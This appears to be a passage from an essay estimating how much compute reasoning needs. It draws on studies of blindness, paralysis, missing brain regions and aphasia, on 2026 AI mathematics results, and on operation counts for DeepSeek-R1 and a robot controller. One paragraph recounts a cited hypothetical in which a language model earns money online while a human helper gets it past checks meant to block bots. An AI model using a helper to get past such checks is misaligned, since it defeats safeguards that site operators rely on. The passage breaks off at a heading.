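This result shows that the visual cortex isn't limited to vision, since it can take part in arithmetic when it receives no signals from the eyes. But this means blind people may be using it to reason. Their ability to reason then doesn't show that a brain could manage without that quarter or so of the cortical surface, and a machine that copied a blind person's reasoning might have to copy some of the work done there.

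It is uncertain whether the extra activity helps. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the blind people who did best at the equations showed the most extra activity, but that could be because they were concentrating harder. As a group, blind people were not clearly better at arithmetic. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, 2020) reports a timed subtraction test in which 24 blind people got 67 per cent right and 15 sighted people got 60 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

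Researchers can test the point more directly by briefly disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Kupers (2007) found that blind people then made more mistakes reading Braille. In another experiment, nine people who had been blind since early childhood heard a noun and had to reply with a suitable verb, such as "eat" for "apple". Pulses over the visual cortex raised their error rate from about 10 to 16 per cent, and most of the errors were in meaning. Sighted people's errors did not increase. So the visual cortex helps blind people process words, and it may well help them process numbers.

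Sighted people provide better evidence about what arithmetic requires, because they solved the equations about as well as the blind group even though their visual cortex did not respond to them. Kanjlia also found no response to the equations in the visual cortex of 13 people who had lost their sight after the age of 17, although their visual areas had unusually strong links with the areas for number. Arithmetic can apparently recruit the visual cortex if blindness begins early enough, but doesn't need it. If so, r in the earlier formula, the fraction of sensorimotor computing that reasoning uses, would be close to zero for the visual cortex during arithmetic. It might be higher for a chemist imagining how two molecules fit together.

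### Blind mathematicians

Some blind people have also done geometry, which seems more likely than arithmetic to need sight. Nicholas Saunderson, for example, lost his sight in his first year of life and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge.

Amalric and colleagues scanned only three blind mathematicians, all men, and only one had been blind from birth. The other two, who had lost their sight by the ages of 10 and 11, judged 67 and 79 per cent of advanced mathematical statements correctly, compared with 63 per cent for sighted mathematicians. The man blind from birth scored 44 per cent; guessing would give 33. His doctorate was in a branch of logic used in computer science, so the low score may reflect his training more than his blindness. On simpler geometrical statements he scored 83 per cent, slightly above the sighted average of 80.

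All three also showed activity in the visual cortex while doing mathematics, so the problem with the arithmetic study applies to them too. Two of them had some sight until about age 10, which suggests that the visual cortex can take on new functions well after infancy.

### Paralysis

Paralysis from birth is harder to study than blindness, because its causes often affect the brain as well. In myelomeningocele, the most serious form of spina bifida, the spinal cord fails to close before birth, and many of the children cannot move their legs normally. Many also have hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain. *Intelligence Quotient in Patients with Myelomeningocele* describes a study by Soare and Raimondi of 173 children with myelomeningocele. IQ was above 80 in 63 per cent of the 133 children with hydrocephalus and in 87 per cent of the 40 without it. The second figure is close to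 the 91 per cent expected in the general population.

Hydrocephalus therefore seems to matter more than the paralysis. Soare and Raimondi also found that children with damage higher up the spine, who can usually move less of the body, tended to have lower IQs. Damage higher up often comes with more severe brain malformations, which could explain the lower IQs, so this finding isn't clear evidence for embodied cognition. These children could still see, hear and use their hands.

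Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited loss of the nerve cells that drive the muscles, gives clearer evidence. Children with its intermediate form can sit but never walk, and they generally score in the normal range on intelligence tests. They do handle objects, though with weak arms, and they watch other people explore rooms on foot.

Motor neuron disease usually begins in adults, who learned to think while they could still move normally. It kills cells in the spinal cord and in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. The physicist Stephen Hawking was diagnosed in 1963, aged 21. He was using a wheelchair by 1974, when he published his prediction that black holes give off radiation. He lost his speech in 1985 and continued to publish for decades.

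Hawking was exceptional, and his disease progressed unusually slowly. Up to half of patients have some change in thinking or behaviour, most often in planning, finding words or understanding other people, although popular accounts often say the disease leaves the mind untouched. Roughly one in seven patients develops frontotemporal dementia, in which parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away. Some studies have also found that patients have more trouble with verbs than with nouns, as embodied theories of language predict.

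The disease often spreads from the motor cortex into areas for planning and language. Damage there would explain these changes, so they don't show that thought needs the motor cortex. The patients with no detectable change are more informative, because they have lost motor cells too.

Even when a limb is missing from birth, its part of the cortex stays active. In *Normalisation of brain connectivity through compensatory behaviour, despite congenital hand absence*, Hahamy, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2015) studied people born without one hand. Activity in the cortical hand areas on the two sides of the brain normally rises and falls together. This link was weaker in the people studied, but closer to normal in those who often used the shorter arm for everyday two-handed tasks.

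### Life without a cerebellum

A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) puts the number of known living cases at 11. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes one of them, a woman in China who went to hospital at 24 because of dizziness. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was 6 or walked until she was 7. She was still unsteady on her feet, but she could understand her doctors and talk with them.

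In every well-studied case of a person born without a cerebellum, the person had problems with both movement and thought, such as late walking, slurred speech, late language or low intelligence. People often retell these cases as proof that the cerebellum is dispensable, which *Small but Mighty*, a review of misunderstandings about the cerebellum, calls a "neuromyth". The severity of the problems varies a great deal. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man of 61 with severe cognitive impairment and a woman of 26 with mild impairment. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a man of 48 who had severe delays in childhood and adolescence but improved over the years. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* notes that small pieces of cerebellum usually remain.

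Claims of normality are also hard to check after the fact. Anatomists dissecting the body of H.C., a man who died in 1939 at 76, found by chance that he had no cerebellum. Mitchell Glickstein argued in 1994 that stories about H.C.'s good motor skills were bogus, and accused those who repeated them of "medical myth making". Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* challenged Glickstein's account using new information about H.C.'s health and employment.

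The cerebellum holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so if neuron count were a good measure of computing, one would expect people without a cerebellum to do far worse than they do. Synapse count fits these cases better, because the cerebellum has only a small share of the brain's synapses. The cases also suggest that the cerebellum does more than control movement, but this inference is weaker. A child who can't walk or talk until 6 or 7 also misses years of play and schooling, which could lower her test scores even if the cerebellum only controlled movement.

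### One hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, to stop severe epilepsy. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone this operation as children. The researchers could recognise the usual networks of brain areas in the remaining hemisphere, and areas in the same network still worked together much as they do in other people. The main difference was stronger links between separate networks. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (2021), Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues studied emotion and social understanding in people with one intact hemisphere, since these normally draw on areas on both sides.

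Early surgery might explain how well these people manage, because children's brains can reorganise more than adults' can. But Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who lost most of one hemisphere to a stroke in adulthood and was high-functioning six years later. His remaining networks also had stronger links with one another than those of 20 healthy people. This is a single case, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient who does surprisingly well.

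People with one hemisphere usually lack half of their visual field and fine control of one hand, and many have a low IQ. The adults in Kliemann's study were doing unusually well for people who had had a hemispherectomy.

These cases don't test the separability premise, because the missing half included association cortex as well as sensory and motor cortex. They are more relevant to B, the brain's running compute. Some people with about half the usual cortex can live independently and hold a conversation, so an estimate for the whole brain probably overstates the minimum compute needed for at least that level of thinking.

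### Hydrocephalus and the "missing" brain

The most extreme popular claims concern hydrocephalus. The British paediatrician John Lorber scanned hundreds of treated patients in the 1970s. According to *Long-term memory*, he reported that fluid filled 95 per cent of the skull in 60 of them, and that half of those 60 had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber thought the student had only about a millimetre of brain tissue where most people have 4.5 centimetres, and that his brain might weigh 50 grams or 150.

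These weights were guesses. An ordinary cerebellum alone weighs about 154 grams, so even the higher guess leaves almost nothing for the rest of the brain. Small errors in measuring such a thin layer also change the estimated weight a lot. If the skull is roughly a sphere holding 1,500 cm³, its inner surface is about 630 cm², and each extra millimetre of tissue adds about 60 grams. A 1970s scanner could easily have been wrong by a few millimetres. Fluid under pressure also squeezes tissue against the skull, so a brain can lose a much larger share of its volume than of its neurons.

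In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French civil servant, a married father of two, whose skull was mostly full of fluid. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95 per cent of people's, though news stories presented him as a normal man with almost no brain. Nobody counted his neurons, so his case doesn't show how much computing capacity he had lost.

Objective data on adults with long-standing enlargement of the brain's fluid spaces are scarce, according to a London team that tested 30 such patients (*Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023*, 2023).

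### Damage to particular areas

If reasoning used the whole cortex, damage to any part of it should weaken reasoning. Researchers usually test this by measuring fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. In a typical question, the person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out which pattern completes it.

In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues tested 80 people with damage to limited parts of the cortex. Damage to the frontal and parietal areas of Duncan's multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and more extensive damage predicted a greater loss. Damage elsewhere in the cortex did not predict a loss. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* cites this finding and also describes a well-known problem: people with major frontal damage may fully understand a rule and still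 fail to follow it.

Studies disagree about whether frontal damage is linked to lower scores on pattern puzzles. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* reports that Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no link, while *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found a moderate one, equivalent to about 7 IQ points. Comparing "frontal" patients with everyone else could easily give mixed results, because the frontal lobes are large and only parts of them belong to Duncan's network. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* criticises several older studies for using tests that don't measure fluid intelligence, and for relying on veterans with penetrating head wounds, which also cause widespread damage that is hard to map.

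Woolgar's result is the best evidence here for the separability premise. The patients were adults, so their brains had little chance to reorganize around the damage as a child's might. They had also lost brain tissue, whereas a blind person has lost only the signals that reach it. If reasoning relied heavily on sensory and motor cortex, damage there should have lowered their scores.

The result is limited because each patient had lost only a small part of the cortex, and the remaining tissue on the other side of the brain may have been enough. Pattern puzzles also test only a narrow part of what a scientist does. And some of the network lies close to the premotor and parietal areas that predict how objects will fall, so a few areas labelled "motor" may well matter for reasoning. The evidence still favours an r much closer to zero than to one.

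### Reasoning without language

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* explains that some philosophers and psychologists believe people think in language, while others believe language only communicates thoughts that already exist. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson defended the second view in 2024. Much of their evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, work out causes and effects, or play chess.

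*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* gives the main evidence against the view that reasoning is independent of language. In one task, patients sorted cards by a changing rule that they had to work out. About 70 per cent found at least two of the six rules, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar performed well. This suggests that people can reason without grammar but may need to know what words mean.

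A group result like this can't settle whether reasoning depends on comprehension, because a stroke that destroys comprehension is often large and may also damage areas used for reasoning. One patient with clearly preserved reasoning is stronger evidence, since such a case shows that reasoning can survive the loss of comprehension. Even in this group, one person with severe comprehension loss scored 70 per cent on a test of arranging pictures into a story.

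Language areas are mostly association cortex, so subtracting perception and movement leaves them in the compute estimate. If reasoning doesn't need them, the estimate includes some compute that reasoning alone wouldn't require. A working scientist would still need them to read other people's results.

### When one sense can replace another

In nearly all these cases, people compensate for a missing ability with others. Blind children count on their fingers less than sighted children do, and *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports a suggestion that they rely more on memory for sounds. Crollen and Collignon conclude that people born blind can match or surpass sighted people at number tasks, but represent numbers differently. Compensation may not always be complete, since *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports a harmful effect in children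 with impaired vision.

Studies of people who lack one sense cannot rule out that a developing mind needs sensory input, because the remaining senses may supply it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, and later earned a degree and wrote books. But she learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her hand, so she depended heavily on touch and movement. Nobody has taken a reasoning test after growing up without any senses or movement, and it is hard to see how anyone could give such a person a test.

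A mathematician can work on a proof while lying still in a dark, quiet room. But the sensory and motor areas of her brain stay active even at rest, so this doesn't show that she could work on the proof if they stopped.

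## What AI models trained mainly on text can and cannot do

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and most leading AI systems of 2026 have one at their core. Language models provide a second test of the separability premise. This test is in one respect cleaner than studying people, because blind people may use their visual cortex to reason, while a model that has only ever processed text has no visual system. If such a model can plan and do science, then planning and science can run without the computation needed for seeing and moving.

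Language models now produce proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, although people have checked only part of this work. The best models have probably learned from images as well as text. Models also start largely from the results of human perception, because people with bodies wrote the text. This is the most serious objection to using them as evidence of how much compute reasoning needs, but it affects the compute needed to train a model much more than the compute needed to run one.

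### Research mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. In September, the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to develop it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

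On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some might contain errors.

Much of this work is still unverified. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects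 most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

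Writing a Lean proof can take more work than finding the argument, so the lack of one is not a sign of error. Epoch AI gives the example of the Erdős disproof, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A Lean proof also may not verify the written argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

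OpenAI's most disputed claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October the company said that a model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is part of another famous prize problem. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof shows that some limiting theory exists without establishing the properties it should have, and that the official description of the problem excludes this type of proof.

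The success rate behind these results is unknown. OpenAI ran its model on thousands of questions and published the successes, and Sutherland has asked for the failures too. But the separability premise doesn't require a high success rate, because even a few hard proofs would show that a system without eyes or hands can do this kind of reasoning. Some of the proofs have passed a mechanical check.

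The implications for the rest of science are less clear. A computer can check a Lean proof quickly and accurately, which gives a model the kind of feedback that Arvind Narayanan thought legal argument lacked. A chemist has to wait for an experiment to test a new hypothesis. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that a machine can reason without a body when it has a reliable checker, but weaker evidence about fields where researchers have to check claims by experiment or observation.

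### Text alone, or text and images?

Few leading models are now text-only, so the systems behind the most impressive results may not be pure language models. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and that Google trained Gemini on photographs, charts, screenshots and video. OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the October manuscripts, so outsiders can't examine what images contributed to its abilities.

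DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a better test because it handles only text. It solved about 80 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest for school students, which was about as well as OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, o1, did. DeepSeek's later text-only model for mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Contest problems are much easier than the research problems of 2026, but they take several steps of abstract reasoning, and most people can't solve them.

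Training on images matters less for the compute a model uses when it runs. A typed equation contains no picture to process. In some designs, a separate network handles images and is idle while the model works on text. In others, the same parameters handle both, so image training may have improved the parameters the model uses for algebra, but the computation behind any such benefit took place during training.

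Xu and colleagues compared each company's image-trained model with its text-only predecessor to see whether training on images improves reasoning. The two models also differ in other ways, so any difference in reasoning may not come from the images. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they are trained on images, but Xu and colleagues could not do this because the companies disclose little about how they train their models.

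### What text leaves out

Xu and colleagues measured how much language models have learned about how people experience things. They used two large collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, and focused on about 4,400 English words found in both. The words were rated on 18 features. Seven did not refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience the thing by smell or touch. The other five concerned movement of the legs, arms, mouth, head or torso.

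The team gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters and ran each model four times. When asked how far it experienced a word through its senses, the model kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how far human beings do. They compared each model's ratings with those of individual people and used the agreement between pairs of people as the standard. The table shows the number of features for which the test found no clear shortfall from that standard.

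| Model | Training | General features (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for use of the hand or arm. Even the lower two correlations are fairly high, so GPT-4 had learned a good deal about handling things from text and images, though less than it had learned about emotion. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because people seldom describe their movements in words, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

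GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that people rated as closely linked with vision. The strength of that link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across the 18 features. It accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in improvement from PaLM to Gemini. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images helped. But they also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so more text or better training might explain much of GPT-4's improvement.

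Qiu (2025) is more optimistic about text, finding that concepts with a human-like structure can emerge from language prediction alone, and that they match both people's judgements and patterns of activity in their brains. The two results are compatible, because a model can place "hammer" close to "nail" and far from "justice" without representing much about how it feels to swing a hammer.

Rating words does not test reasoning, and someone who misjudges how much the torso contributes to swinging can still prove a theorem. DeepSeek's models show how much the two abilities can differ. V3 falls short of people in rating the sensory and motor features of words, but R1, which the company built by further training V3, reasons well about mathematics. The separability premise predicts this combination, and it would be surprising if mathematical reasoning depended on detailed knowledge of sensation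 and movement.

### The inherited-perception objection

Language models may have avoided the work of perception only because people had already done it. To write that a glass shattered on the tiles, a person first has to pick out the glass, the floor and the event from a stream of light and sound. A model that reads the sentence gets the result without doing that work. On this view, language models succeed by using other people's perception, so their success doesn't show that reasoning can do without perception.

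Sun (2026) makes a general version of this point in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a traffic light. A busy junction contains cars, pedestrians, speeds and intentions, and the light reduces all of it to red, yellow or green. The driver's reasoning can be very simple because the light has removed most of the complexity. Sun adds that no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction that the symbols leave out. If words are like traffic lights, abstract reasoning seems to need little compute partly because the count leaves out the compute-intensive stage of reducing the world to words.

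The objection also applies to systems that learn from data other than text. Ma and Narayanan cite the accurate prediction of protein structures as evidence that programs without bodies can master hard subjects. But AlphaFold, the best-known program for this, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. The Yang–Mills proof likewise builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks the harder half is a long way off because no comparable earlier work exists for it. Human mathematicians also build on one another's work, so relying on earlier work doesn't show that the model lacked reasoning of its own.

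Game-playing programs are the best counterexample. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and Go, and it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. This shows that a machine can acquire expert judgement without human experience when the task requires no perception. AlphaZero started with a complete description of the board, including the exact square of every piece.

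A well-posed mathematics problem, like a board game, contains everything needed to solve it. Planning a journey or designing an experiment also requires knowledge of the world, and for that a language model relies heavily on what people have noticed and written down. The blind people who inferred the texture of a hippo's skin from the kind of animal it is relied on similarly indirect knowledge, although they also had touch and hearing. The objection therefore seems right about where much of a model's knowledge comes from.

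### Training data and running compute

Even so, the objection gives little reason to raise estimates of the compute that a finished model needs. The people who wrote the text had to use their visual systems, but only once. A navigator who looks up a logarithm in a printed table doesn't repeat the years of calculation that went into the table. Similarly, a model that has learned from text that dropped glasses break can use that fact without processing an image of a glass each time.

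Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train the 2020 model GPT-3. They consider language alone an inefficient way to learn about the senses, since a child learns what a flower is from far fewer words. If they are right, a model trained only on text needs more training data, and more training compute, than one that also learns from sight and touch.

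Inherited perception could still increase running compute when a model has to rebuild a scene from a description, such as to work out whether a sofa will go round a bend in a staircase. People do this partly with circuits that evolved for space and movement, while a text model has to use whatever its training produced, which may be less efficient. Lower efficiency would raise k in the earlier formula, the compute that reasoning takes on chips relative to what it takes in the brain.

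In the other situation, nobody has written down the relevant facts. A model investigating a new material can't look up how the material behaves. Either a person observes it and types in a description, so that a human brain does the perceptual computing, or the machine processes the images itself. Basic image processing adds little compute. By Carlsmith's figures, labelling ten photographs a second takes about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that is probably enough to match a brain. But labelling photographs is a small part of what people do with their eyes, and a scientist at a bench needs to do more than that.

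### Do animal skills have to come first?

Some leading AI researchers think language is the wrong place to start in building AI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, said in a September 2025 interview that understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He regards language as a thin layer on top, much as Moravec had described reasoning. He objects that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas a squirrel learns from the results of its own actions.

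Sutton's remark is about what researchers need to understand, and even if it were entirely correct, it would not make a reasoning machine much more expensive to run. A squirrel's brain weighs less than 10 grams and a human's about 1,500, so if reasoning needed only a squirrel's abilities underneath it, those abilities would add less than 1 per cent to the total brain mass. The argument that dangerous AI could be cheap would still hold if Sutton were right, provided that chips could do what a squirrel's brain does about as efficiently.

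The results of 2026 also count against the strong reading of Sutton's view, that machines must master animal skills before they can reason. Language models now prove new theorems, while Zador and colleagues note that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Sutton could answer that proving theorems is not the same as understanding the world, or that systems of this kind will stall. Even so, machines began proving theorems before mastering animal skills, which is the reverse of the order that the strong reading predicts.

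Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for vision, bases his case on data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun takes the two optic nerves to carry about 2 million bytes a second, which gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. LeCun infers that systems limited to text will never reach human-level intelligence. He favours models that learn from video by predicting what comes next. Zador and colleagues explain that his design predicts an abstract summary of the future scene rather than every pixel.

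The calculation measures how much data reaches the brain, which may be very different from how much a child learns. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, the same 16,000 hours would yield only about 70 million bytes, over a million times less. Most of what the eye sends at one moment can be predicted from what it sent the moment before. LeCun accepts that the data are repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a system can learn only from patterns that recur. Neither figure measures how much data a system needs in order to reason. A child born blind receives none of this visual data but can still become a mathematician. LeCun's argument does more to explain why text models are clumsy with the physical world than to prove that they can't reason.

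Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and co-founder of World Labs, argued in a November 2025 essay that spatial intelligence is the foundation of human thought and the next step for AI. Her examples include the discovery of the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick made partly by building physical models and moving the pieces until they fitted. She also pointed out that models trained on images were still poor at estimating distances and sizes and at rotating objects mentally.

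Of these arguments, Li's DNA example is the most relevant to the separability premise, because it concerns the kind of science that might be dangerous. But it doesn't show that the work needs human vision, because a program that stores the coordinates of every atom can calculate whether two pieces fit. A machine scientist would still need some way to reason about shape. The estimate should include the compute for that reasoning, which could be much less than a whole visual system needs.

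### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with these critics that intelligence needs grounding, but they do not think it needs a body. They define intelligence as four abilities: pursuing goals, predicting, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They then ask what each one requires.

In their view, prediction requires no grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone, but the other three do require it. An agent can't learn causes, for example, without acting and seeing what changes. The environment only has to obey consistent rules, so it can be software. A proof checker is a small example of such an environment. The model proposes a step, and the checker accepts or rejects it based on logic, not on what people tend to write.

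Their larger example is a language model that tries to earn a certain amount of money on the internet. It could write and sell software, track which products earn the most and change its plans accordingly. A human helper gives it the goal, moves money and gets it past checks meant to block bots, but follows instructions and contributes no ideas.

The helper matters more than Ma and Narayanan acknowledge. In their example the helper's tasks are minor, but if the goal were to grow a bacterium, the helper would do nearly all the seeing and handling. They themselves expect that AI will probably first arise through embodiment, because it is so difficult to build a digital world that is rich and consistent enough.

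They also assume that computation and energy are so abundant that they place essentially no limit on running the agent. Their argument, if it works, shows that an intelligent agent without a body is possible, but not that it could run on little compute or energy. A machine that had to work out from text what an animal sees at a glance might need more compute than one with a camera.

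## What reasoning and robot control cost in today's AI systems

The transfer premise is that chips could reason with about as little compute as the brain does. We can now test it by estimating how many operations AI systems use to reason and to control robots. In contest mathematics, the premise easily holds. On a mid-range estimate of the brain's compute, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses less than a hundredth of the operations that the non-sensorimotor half of a contestant's brain uses on the same problem. We can't make the same comparison for handling objects, because no robot does it as well as a person.

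Today's systems also seem to reverse Moravec's paradox when one compares their parameter counts. Most robot controllers have a few billion parameters, while the leading language models probably have trillions, which would suggest that moving is easier than reasoning. Much of this reversal disappears when one compares operations per second instead.

### A reasoning model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies every parameter it uses by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter.

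R1 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for any one token. In R1's case that is about 37 billion:

2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

If R1 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem, the rule gives 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and this step takes more compute as the text grows. In R1's design, attention adds about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the 10,000th token, or two-thirds of the rule's figure for a single token. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, it adds about a third, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

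The AIME, the school contest that R1 mostly solved, gives people three hours for 15 problems, or 720 seconds each. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and half of that serves perception and movement, the other half gets through

0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 720 s = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

On these figures, k, the compute the work takes on chips divided by the compute it takes in the brain, is about 0.003. It would be about 0.3 at the bottom of Carlsmith's preferred range for the brain, 10¹³ FLOP/s, and 0.00003 at the top, so R1 would use less compute than the brain throughout that range.

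This test favours the machine, because contest problems resemble thousands of published ones. A person who had studied that many might also need less than 12 minutes. Research takes longer, and companies don't publish the sizes of their models that do research mathematics. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its flagship on more than 100,000 chips and charges $50 per million output tokens, but neither figure is enough to work out how many operations a token takes. A model with ten times R1's active parameters, generating 100 tokens a second, would use about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, not counting attention. To reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI would have to run about 14 such streams at once, which it may well do on hard problems.

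Counting operations also understates the hardware a model needs. At 30 tokens a second, R1 uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1/300 of what an H100 can do. But its parameters fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 holds 80, so one copy needs nine of these chips. Companies spread the expense by serving many users from the same copy. A machine that ran its own copy for reasoning would need all that memory but use little of the chips' computing power.

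The compute used for training also falls within the estimated range for a human brain. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erdil estimates that the brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP during a human upbringing.

### A robot controller

Most recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which are language models that can process images and have been trained further to output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best documented, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. Its 4-billion-parameter backbone includes a vision encoder of 400 million parameters, which processes the camera images. The rest of the backbone interprets the images together with the instructions, and an "action expert" of 860 million parameters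 computes the movements.

In each pass the model produces 50 movement commands, which it refines in five steps. Three cameras supply images that the encoder cuts into 1,024 patches each. Assuming that the images and instructions reach the backbone as about 1,000 tokens, a pass takes

Vision encoder: 2 × 0.4 billion × 3,072 patches = 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP

Backbone: 2 × 3.6 billion × 1,000 tokens = 7.2 × 10¹² FLOP

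Action expert: 2 × 0.86 billion × 50 commands × 5 steps = 0.4 × 10¹² FLOP

Each run of the model takes about 10¹³ FLOP in total. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 commands a second, and they use only the first 15 or 25 commands in each set before the model produces a new one. The model therefore runs two or three times a second, which takes 2 to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ai and colleagues measured 38 milliseconds for the simplest kind of pass on one H100, which could do at most about 4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so the estimate of 10¹³ FLOP per run is plausible.

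R1 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as this controller, but the controller uses roughly ten times as many operations per second. The controller processes a thousand tokens of new images on every pass, while R1 adds only about 30 tokens a second to text it has already processed. Parameter counts can therefore be a misleading guide to compute use, although this comparison depends on R1's speed, which its operators can change.

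Perception accounts for nearly all of the controller's operations, and the action expert for only about 4 per cent. Physical Intelligence can also add a 14-billion-parameter model that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues used four H100s for 1.25 seconds to make each set of pictures, and made a new set at least every four seconds. That averages at least 1.25 H100s running continuously, which is at least three times what the controller needs in its slowest configuration.

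### Why controllers have few parameters

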